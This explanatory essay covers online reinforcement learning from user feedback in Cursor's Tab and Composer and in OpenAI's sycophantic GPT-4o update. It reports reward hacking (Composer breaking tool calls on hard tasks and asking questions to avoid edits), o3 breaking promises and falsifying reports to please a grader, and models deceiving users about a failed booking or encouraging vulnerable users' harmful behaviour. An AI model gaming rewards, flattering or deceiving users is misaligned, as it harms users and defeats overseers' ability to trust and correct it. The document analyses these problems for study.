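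### A suggestion or silence

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit. It can show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key, or it can show nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reports that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day.

The problem is close to a contextual bandit. The context is the code, the action is to show a particular suggestion or nothing, and the programmer's reaction usually comes within seconds. Accepting a suggestion changes the code that Tab sees next, but the programmer would often have typed something similar anyway.

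A wrong suggestion distracts someone who is concentrating, so Tab should show nothing when it cannot predict what the programmer will do. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter for this. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that the filter computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained its suggestion model to withhold bad suggestions, because that model already represents the code in detail.

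Jackson and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, then showing it has an

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward makes a suggestion in exactly those cases. The method works for any threshold c, because rewards of 1 − c and −c give an expected reward of p − c. The overall acceptance rate will be higher than the threshold, since the threshold applies to the least promising suggestion that Tab still shows.

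The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer. If they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 70, the new model would make 79 suggestions, of which they would accept 30 and reject 49. The total simplified reward would roughly double, from 5 to a little over 10.

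### The policy gradient

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, a method that makes well-rewarded actions more probable. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and R(s, a) the reward. The average reward in that situation is Σ π(a|s) R(s, a), and the direction in which to change the weights to increase it is

∇ Σ π(a|s) R(s, a) = Σ π(a|s) · ∇log π(a|s) · R(s, a)

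The two sides are equal because ∇π = π · ∇log π. The right-hand side is an average over actions the model takes, so Cursor can estimate it from live traffic. For each suggestion, a program computes the change in the weights that would make that suggestion more probable and multiplies it by the reward. It then averages the results across suggestions. Accepting a suggestion shifts the weights to make it more probable, while rejecting it shifts them a third as much in the opposite direction.

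Silence has a reward of 0 and pushes nowhere. It becomes more common only as rejections make suggestions less probable, and this can be hard to undo. If a single weight sets the log-odds of suggesting something, and the model currently does so with probability q, the average push towards suggesting is

q(1 − q)(p − 0.25)

With p = 0.45, the push is 0.05 when the model suggests half the time, but only 0.002 when it suggests 1% of the time. A model that has almost stopped making suggestions in some kind of code would therefore be slow to resume them if they became useful.

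The equation holds only for on-policy data, meaning actions chosen by the version of the model that Cursor is updating. Suppose Tab can show a short suggestion with an expected reward of 0.1 or a long one with an expected reward of 0.2. The current version shows each half the time, so ∇log π has a size of 0.5 for both. The previous version showed the short one 80% of the time.

| | Data from the current version | Data from the previous version |
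|---|---|---|
| Push towards the short suggestion | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.040 |
| Push towards the long suggestion | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.050 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.020 |
| Net effect | 0.025 towards the long one | 0.020 towards the short one |

The old data move the model towards the worse suggestion, simply because the old version showed it more often.

An engineer can correct for this as in inverse propensity scoring, by weighting each record by its probability under the new version divided by its probability under the old one. This is risky for long texts because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the new version makes every token 2% more probable, the correction factor is about 7 for a text of 100 tokens and about 400 million for one of 1,000.

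Cursor's solution is to replace the model quickly. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, that is 25 to 33 million requests per step, not far below the 36 million events in Yahoo's week of test data.

### Short suggestions and padded ones

The simplified reward is the same for every accepted suggestion. A closing bracket that programmers accept 95% of the time therefore has an expected reward of 0.70, compared with 0.10 for a ten-line function that they accept 35% of the time, although the function would save far more typing.

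GitHub ran into this problem with Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, its engineers originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. They now also measure how many characters programmers accept and keep. Their new model improved by 20% on that measure and by 12% on acceptance rate.

Longer suggestions are not necessarily better. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning produced overlong completions with too many comments, so the engineers had to penalise unnecessary comments.

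Cursor's actual reward for Tab accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility that Tab will jump to another place in the code and make more suggestions there. The second factor goes slightly beyond a bandit because it gives credit for later opportunities. Jackson and colleagues do not give the formula.

Programmers also accept suggestions before running the code, and may delete most of it ten minutes later. To judge its agents, Cursor tracks a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code still in the codebase after fixed intervals. A longer interval improves the measure but delays it, the same trade-off Thumbtack faced.

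### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer can read and edit files, run commands, and search the code and the web. It learns mainly in simulated sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model attempts each coding task several times and training reinforces the better attempts. In live use, a programmer makes a request once and sees one attempt, so training cannot compare several attempts and again has only the partial feedback of a bandit. The advantage of live training is that it involves a real person, who is much harder to simulate than a computer.

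Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described Cursor's live training in March 2026. Each cycle has four steps.

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version and turns programmers' reactions into rewards.
2. The training program adjusts all of the model's weights.
3. Engineers run the new version on a set of tests to check that it has not become significantly worse.
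4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. The rewards are still noisy, so each step needs a large batch. Training on older data would also make it easier to reinforce a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

The tests in the third step include CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Its median task requires changing 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and its task descriptions are much shorter. These tests protect programmers from a sudden drop in quality. A slow decline could still get through if the engineers compared each version only with the one before. If they could detect only drops of more than one point, a version that was 0.3 points worse would pass, and four such releases a day would lower the score by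 more than eight points in a week. Comparing each release with a fixed older version would reveal the decline.

Cursor reported these changes from an A/B test of Composer 1.5 among people using Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The programmer sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

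The quality gains are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error, although with this much traffic even small differences can be reliable. The faster responses may explain some of the drop in complaints. The training rewards also come from programmers' reactions and from edits, so the first two rows probably measure something close to what the model learned to increase. An independent check, such as an expert review of a random sample of the code, would give stronger evidence of whether the code itself improved.

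Composer's simulated training addresses speed directly by penalizing effort, which combines the numbers of tokens, tool calls and turns. The penalty grows more slowly as effort increases. With one choice of constants, the penalty for x units is 2(√(1 + x) − 1), so the first three units add 2, while three more after the first 99 add only 0.3. An extra step is obvious to someone who asked for a small fix but hardly noticeable to someone who has started a long job. This kind of penalty partly solves the problem that a fixed penalty per second causes for a router.

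### Broken tool calls

Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting a gap between what it measures and what its designers want. Live training offers many such gaps, because there can be faults in how the editor records a reaction, how a program filters the records, or how the formula scores them. Jackson and colleagues describe two hacks by Composer.

The first involved invalid tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained one, so those examples could never bring a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

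If a satisfied programmer gives a reward of 1 and a dissatisfied one gives −1, a task with success probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1.

| Chance of success | Try the task | Break the call, example discarded | Break the call, reward of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

Discarding an example is equivalent to giving it a reward of 0, because neither changes the weights. Breaking the call therefore has a higher expected reward than attempting the task whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

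The threshold can be even higher. Many policy gradient algorithms reduce noise by subtracting the average reward from every reward, so that only better-than-average results are reinforced. A discarded example then counts as an average result. If Composer succeeds on 70% of tasks, its average reward is 0.4, and a broken call is the better choice on any task with less than a 70% chance of success. As difficult tasks disappear from the data, the average reward on the remaining tasks rises, and so does the threshold.

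The company's statistics would also improve as the product got worse. Suppose half of all tasks have an 80% chance of success and the other half have a 20% chance, for a true success rate of 50%. If the model breaks its calls on the harder half and those attempts end there, the true success rate falls to 40%, but the rate in the remaining records rises to 80%.

Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the table, a reward of −1 for a broken call makes trying the task the better choice whenever there is any chance of success. With a reward of −0.5, a broken call would still be the better choice on tasks with less than a 25% chance of success.

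### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and a bad edit could lower the reward. Asking a clarifying question carried no such risk, so Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

This is the same structure as in Tab, where making no suggestion earns 0. It suited Tab because programmers had not asked for its suggestions. A programmer who gives Composer a task usually wants an edit, although a question is sometimes the right response. Suppose a correct edit earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and asking a question subtracts 0.3 because the programmer has to answer it. Composer receives two requests and has a 40% chance of getting each right without asking. One is ambiguous, and an answer would raise the chance to 90%. The other is clear but difficult, so an answer would not help.

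| | Ambiguous request | Clear but difficult request |
|---|---|---|
| Edit immediately | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Ask, with no cost for asking | 0 | 0 |
| Ask and then edit, including the cost of the question | 0.5 | −0.5 |

If asking has no downside and the model never has to make the edit, asking is better than editing immediately for both requests. When all the upsides and downsides are counted, asking is better only for the ambiguous request. Jackson and colleagues write that a quirk in their reward kept asking the safer choice however rarely Composer edited, and that its editing rate would have collapsed without a correction. The team noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

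The A/B test measured the share of edits that stay in the code, which could have made this hack look like progress. Suppose that of 100 requests, 60 are easy and 40 are difficult, and that programmers keep 90% of the easy edits and 50% of the difficult ones. If Composer makes all 100 edits, programmers keep 74% of them. If it asks questions about the difficult requests and makes only the easy edits, the share rises to 90%, but programmers keep only 54 edits instead of 74.

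### Whether real users expose hacks sooner

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real programmers have work to finish, so they are likely to notice when the model cheats, and each attempted hack can reveal a flaw to fix.

The two hacks are weak evidence that unforgiving users expose reward hacking. The team caught the unnecessary questions by monitoring how often Composer edited, and it does not say that programmers' complaints exposed either hack. Programmers may well have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding their reactions to the broken calls, and Composer avoided the penalty for bad edits by asking questions. Users' complaints can expose a hack only if they affect the reward or somebody reads them.

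Jackson and colleagues also note that raising the reward must produce a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. This does not apply to reward hacks, which are by definition cases where the reward does not capture what users want.

Monitoring also catches hacks in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes training tasks in which the model has to rebuild a feature that Cursor has removed from a working program. Cursor's automated monitoring tools found that in one case the model worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third party's interface. Earlier, while training Composer 2, Cursor's staff noticed the model writing long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes using only the terminal.

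Live training rules out some hacks. For example, when a programmer asks for a new feature, the model can't recover a deleted original because none exists. Real requests also include vague instructions and changes of mind, which designers of simulated tasks can easily overlook.

But programmers can react only to what they notice. They see an unnecessary question at once, but may not discover a missing security check until months after training has rewarded the edit. They may also misjudge how much a tool helps them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* quotes Quentin Anthony, a developer who took part in a study of AI coding tools. Anthony compares language models to a button that may solve the whole problem in one press, and asks whether people keep pressing it even when the chance is 1%. Someone who thinks this way might keep using an agent that wastes their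 time.

Live feedback is probably faster at exposing annoyances that users notice, while simulations with known answers are better for catching errors that users miss. A reward hack in a simulation wastes only the company's computing time, but customers have to put up with one in live training until someone fixes the reward.

### Long tasks and targeted hints

Most sessions with Composer were still short in March 2026, and feedback usually came within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours at a time. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because the programmer would judge a finished result.

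If the typical task grows from 10 minutes to three hours, the same amount of agent work produces one-eighteenth as many reactions. A batch that once took two hours to collect would take 36. Cursor could wait for a full batch, which slows learning, or train on smaller batches, which are noisier. It might also release a new version while a long task is still running, in which case different policies would produce the beginning and end of the task. In simulated training, Cursor updates the weights in the middle of a task to keep the later steps closer to on-policy.

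A company can learn more from scarce feedback by predicting the reactions users don't give. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) combines users' ratings with a model's predictions of their satisfaction. In tests with more than 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, this made confidence intervals 40% narrower than in a standard A/B test. Ratings alone would need almost three times as much data for the same precision. However, the method is for comparing agents. An agent trained to raise the predicted satisfaction could learn to exploit the predictor's errors.

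Long tasks also make credit assignment harder. When Composer 2 fills its context window, it summarises its progress and continues from the summary. Every token it generates during the task, including the summaries, receives the same final reward, so training discourages summaries that omit essential information.

A single wrong step, however, is hard to detect from such a reward. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls, and one of them names a tool that does not exist. The agent gets an error message and carries on, and its chance of success falls from 70% to 69.5%. A learner would need about 67,000 runs with the mistake and as many without it for that difference to be twice its standard error.

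For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a method that corrects a mistake at the message where it happens. Engineers identify the faulty message and insert a short hint just before it, such as a reminder of which tools are available. The same model then recomputes its probabilities. The hint might lower the probability of calling an unavailable tool from 0.6 to 0.05 and raise the probability of a valid replacement from 0.3 to 0.8. Training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, for that message only, while the final reward still applies to the whole run. The model with the hint acts as the teacher and the model without it as the student, which should eventually avoid the mistake without a reminder.

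Cursor used these hints for several behaviours, from coding style to communication. They work when someone can recognise the mistake and describe a better action, so they are less useful when an early decision looks sensible and turns out to be wrong only 100 steps later. An engineer who did not know that the supplier's record leads to the contract could not write a hint for the office agent to look there first. Cursor does not compare Composer 2.5 with and without the hints, so their contribution to its better benchmark scores is unknown.

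Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. The published accounts of Tab and Composer describe Cursor's methods before then.

### Whether training makes a model side with its grader

Composer could have developed both hacks without learning how Cursor scored its output. Some broken calls happen by accident, and if training penalizes genuine attempts that fail but not broken calls on difficult tasks, those calls become more common. A more worrying possibility is that a model learns to infer what its grader (the process that scores its output) rewards, and acts on that.

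*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, which is a particular way of getting a higher score. A model can habitually skip difficult tests without reasoning about the grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. Ordinary tests therefore cannot distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that does what its developers want.

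The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy then uses double quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap in the grader's favour is 30 percentage points.

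The documents have to include both preferences because a model that learned only that the grader likes double quotation marks might use them assuming that users like them too. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a model may not believe the prompt or may recognise the test.

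The team applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), shows a clear trend on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but mixed results on two other tests. One of those two, in which the model solved programming exercises as an agent, is the closest of the four to Composer's work.

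In the promise task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then needs that tool to finish the job. For this experiment, the documents described one authority that values finishing the task and another that values honesty.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
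| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. The late version can look honest or dishonest, depending on which it predicts the grader prefers.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by rewriting the tests. On one style preference, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 and 2.5 are also built on Kimi K2.5, but Cursor trained them differently, so the result may not apply to them.

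The o3 findings come from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and OpenAI's released models get further training. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The study therefore shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, but not how often this happens in products.

Cursor's live training differs helpfully in that its rewards start from real users' reactions. A model that pursued those rewards would often do what programmers want. The rewards fail to match what programmers want when Cursor misreads or discards a reaction, as it did with the broken calls, or when the programmer cannot tell good code from bad.

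Reward-seeking would also make each fix less reassuring. If broken calls are only a habit, penalising them should remove it. A reward-seeking model would stop making them because they no longer earn reward, and would still be inclined to exploit the next gap in the reward scheme. Cursor could use the same method to find out which description fits Composer better. It could train one copy on documents in which broken calls are penalised and another on documents in which they are discarded, then compare how often each copy breaks a call on difficult tasks.

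## The GPT-4o update trained on thumbs-up ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A programmer can test Composer's code by running it, but someone who asks ChatGPT whether to quit a job has no such test and may give a thumbs up to the answer they were hoping for.

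### A whole reply as one action

A language model writes a reply token by token, so each token could count as a separate action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, however, the score usually applies to the finished reply. It comes from a reward model trained on people's judgements to predict which replies they prefer. *Back to Basics* (2024) explains that the steps in between hardly matter because the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token, so the environment adds nothing unpredictable. That leaves a bandit problem, with the prompt as the context and the whole reply as the action. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) makes the same argument about training on problems with checkable answers. Some algorithms do treat each token as an action, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the reward still applies to the reply as a whole.

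The argument fails for a conversation, because the next state includes the person's next message, which depends on the reply and which nobody can know in advance. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) sets up the full problem, with the whole history as the state and a reward that may come only at the end, for example when a customer's problem is solved. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes single-turn training, which takes a conversation from a dataset and ends the episode after one reply, so a reply that delights someone today but loses them their savings next month can still earn the full reward.

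### The release and the rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several rewards, based on factors including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. OpenAI often tests many small changes separately, then combines them into one update. The April update combined the reward based on thumbs ratings with other changes, including changes to memory and fresher data.

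OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test liked it. Four employees told the New York Times that these users were also more likely to come back daily to this version, known internally as HH (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI's pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' doubts.

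The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. OpenAI also acknowledged more serious effects, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

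That earlier version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the restored version as one of them. OpenAI kept that version because the company did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### How an added reward can reverse the ranking

Suppose an employee has written an email accusing a supplier of fraud over a price rise and asks ChatGPT whether to send it. A frank reply points out that the contract allows price rises, while a flattering reply praises the email and urges the employee to send it. The primary reward, which covers accuracy and helpfulness, is 0.80 for the frank reply and 0.60 for the flattering one. The thumbs reward, a predicted chance of approval, is 0.50 for the frank reply and 0.90 for the flattering one. Before training, the model writes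 the flattering reply 20% of the time.

| Weights | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Share of flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary 1 | **0.80** | 0.60 | 3% |
| Primary 0.8, thumbs 0.2 | **0.74** | 0.66 | 10% |
| Primary 0.6, thumbs 0.4 | 0.68 | **0.72** | 27% |

The ranking reverses once the thumbs reward has more than a third of the weight. The last column uses a formula that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse. If training raises the reward while keeping the model close to its starting point, the ideal result is

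new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β sets how hard the training pushes. The table uses β = 10. With β = 50, the 27% in the last row would become 65%.

In the second row, the frank reply still scores higher, but flattering replies are three times as common as under the primary reward alone. A new reward can therefore increase flattery without outweighing the primary one. This fits OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened a primary reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

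The example also shows how testing changes separately can miss a problem. If two changes each move a fifth of the weight to a signal that favours flattery as much as the thumbs reward does, either one alone gives the second row, where the better reply still wins. Both together give the third row. OpenAI similarly said in its early assessment that changes that had looked beneficial individually may have tipped the balance when combined.

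Reward models often give higher scores to replies that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score replies to questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, comparing 64 replies that agreed with 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. The team conjectures that the bias is stronger when the rater also wrote the prompt, because people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. The ChatGPT users who give thumbs ratings also wrote the prompts, but nobody has yet tested the conjecture on them.

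### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI states as fact that the update included the new reward, that its release checks did not measure sycophancy, and that it released the model despite testers' doubts. It is less certain about the cause, saying that it "believes" the changes together weakened the primary reward and that user feedback likely amplified the problem. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

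Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much that reward contributed to the sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier of the two, attributes the problem to OpenAI focusing too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that OpenAI's teams had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but give no measurements to support it.

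It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post on OpenAI's longer account, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently never used thumbs data this way before. OpenAI's shorter account describes such data as a regular part of training, so the new part may have been the separate reward.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that isolates the effect of such a reward. The researchers trained three versions of a model for Meta's chatbot, changing only the weight on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji users can attach to a reply. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

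| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

About one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so the 28% gain adds about 28 hearts per 100,000 replies. That seems too small to justify a 16% drop in helpfulness.

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one in the training data. The model trained with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. As at Thumbtack, a correlation across users did not mean that raising the proxy would improve the outcome.

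The experiment shows that even a modest weight on users' reactions can make a model's tone more cheerful and the model less helpful. It did not measure sycophancy, so it cannot establish what happened at OpenAI.

### When the system changes its raters

When a news site stops showing sport to older readers, the feedback loop distorts only the data. In a second kind of loop, the system changes its users, and their changed reactions become its next training data. If the employee gets used to praise, they may find a frank reply rude and give it a thumbs down that they would not have given a year earlier.

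There is evidence for part of this loop. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Participants rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Testing whether months of flattery would make people harder to satisfy with frank answers would take a much longer study.

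### Targeting a few vulnerable users

A model can also learn which users are easiest to please. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one set of therapy-like conversations, 2% of the users gave a thumbs up when the model encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to encourage such behaviour in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

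The invented approval rates below show why so small a group can matter.

| Policy | Approval from most users (98%) | Approval from vulnerable users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for vulnerable users only | 80% | 90% | **80.2%** |

A contextual bandit is designed to choose different actions for different people, which here leads it to the third policy. In an A/B test, that policy would appear to be an improvement of 1.2 percentage points. Real groups may be even smaller than the one in this example. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test with 100,000 users would include about 70 such people.

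Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. Adding safety data during training improved scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. In another scenario, a booking tool failed and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the team used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the first model stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking.

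These users were simulated, and the team calls one of its four scenarios unrealistic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) later analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort people's beliefs, judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorting beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got more thumbs up than the baseline.

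Sharma and colleagues did not test whether training on these ratings would make Claude worse, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. But given their finding, we can't defend thumbs ratings by arguing that real users would mark such conversations down.

### Whether a longer horizon would help

Full reinforcement learning could address this by extending the episode beyond the reply, so that training accounts for later effects, including harm that appears weeks afterwards. But it would also reward the model for any gain that comes from making the person easier to please.

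In the next example, two people each have ten conversations with a chatbot. The numbers are the undiscounted expected rewards from their ratings. The first person follows bad advice and regrets it. The second person dislikes flattery at first but comes to depend on it.

| | First conversation | Each of the next nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regretful person, frank reply | 0.5 | 0.6 | **5.9** |
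| Regretful person, flattering reply | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| Dependent person, frank reply | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Dependent person, flattering reply | 0.4 | 0.9 | **8.5** |

A bandit would choose the flattering reply for the first person and the frank one for the second, while an algorithm that maximises the total would do the reverse. The longer horizon corrects the mistake with the first person but introduces one with the second, because the total can rise either when replies improve or when the person becomes less critical.

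The correction also depends on users' regret showing up in their ratings. Sharma and colleagues found cases of people acting on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, for example by ending relationships. Most of them still held those beliefs, so their later ratings would show no sign of harm, however long a period the algorithm optimized over.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had already shown the second problem in a simulation. Each simulated user's taste is a direction on a circle, and it drifts towards content the user expects to see more of. Users with certain tastes choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage. The team measured engagement under users' current tastes, then scored the same choices by users' initial tastes and by the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations.

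| Recommender maximises | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | **7.49** | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | **6.21** | **4.57** |

The recommender that planned further ahead raised engagement by about a third, but users got nothing of value as judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender also shifted tastes, though less. The penalty worked because the designers could specify which shifts to trust. This is harder for a chatbot, since some shifts are legitimate, as when a good argument changes a person's mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for when it can influence users' preferences, and finds that each either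 risks unwanted influence or is too cautious.

Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation to reward manipulation, so it shows that manipulation can happen but not how often it does. There is less evidence from language models. When Williams and colleagues trained over up to ten steps, they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but the training was too unstable to make this reassuring.

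Other experiments suggest that training on whole conversations instead of single replies can help, but not much if the same faulty judge scores every reply. In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025), one bandit chooses how much weight to give helpfulness and harmlessness for each type of user, and learns from a rating of the whole five-turn conversation. This produced better conversations than fixed weights did, though language models played the users and gave the ratings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* also trained on whole conversations, but its reward was the average score of the individual replies, and the model still learned tricks such as asking several questions at once.

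OpenAI's first response to the incident included a plan to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. How it measures satisfaction will matter, because daily use, which reportedly exposed a problem with GPT-5's router, had favoured HH. A better measure might be to ask a sample of people a month later what they did with the advice and how it turned out. OpenAI would do best to use this measure as a check and keep it out of training, where a model could learn to influence it as it can other ratings.

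### Tests and the power to block a release

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. In a simple test, testers ask the model the same factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's wrong guess, and check whether the answer changes. The work of Williams and colleagues suggests that this test is necessary but can miss a model that misbehaves only with certain people. Testers should therefore also vary the user information given to the model, and staff should read conversations like those used to train it.

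Engineers can also change how they combine rewards. Han and colleagues suggest counting Love reactions only when a reply is already helpful enough. In the email example, a minimum primary reward of 0.7 would rule out the flattering reply however many people liked it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement with false beliefs more common. With the weights in the last row of the email example, this penalty is 0.04, the difference between the two rewards, and it would hold flattering replies at 20%. They have not tested the penalty, and it requires a program that reliably detects when a reply endorses a false belief.

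Willison considers the decision to let good A/B results override other evidence in April 2025 the biggest mistake. Better tests would not have been enough if A/B results could still override them. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those with personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

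GPT-5, released that August, was less validating. A Stanford psychiatrist who helped evaluate it found it better at detecting mental health problems, but said it could not identify harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI says it has since improved its safeguards in long conversations.

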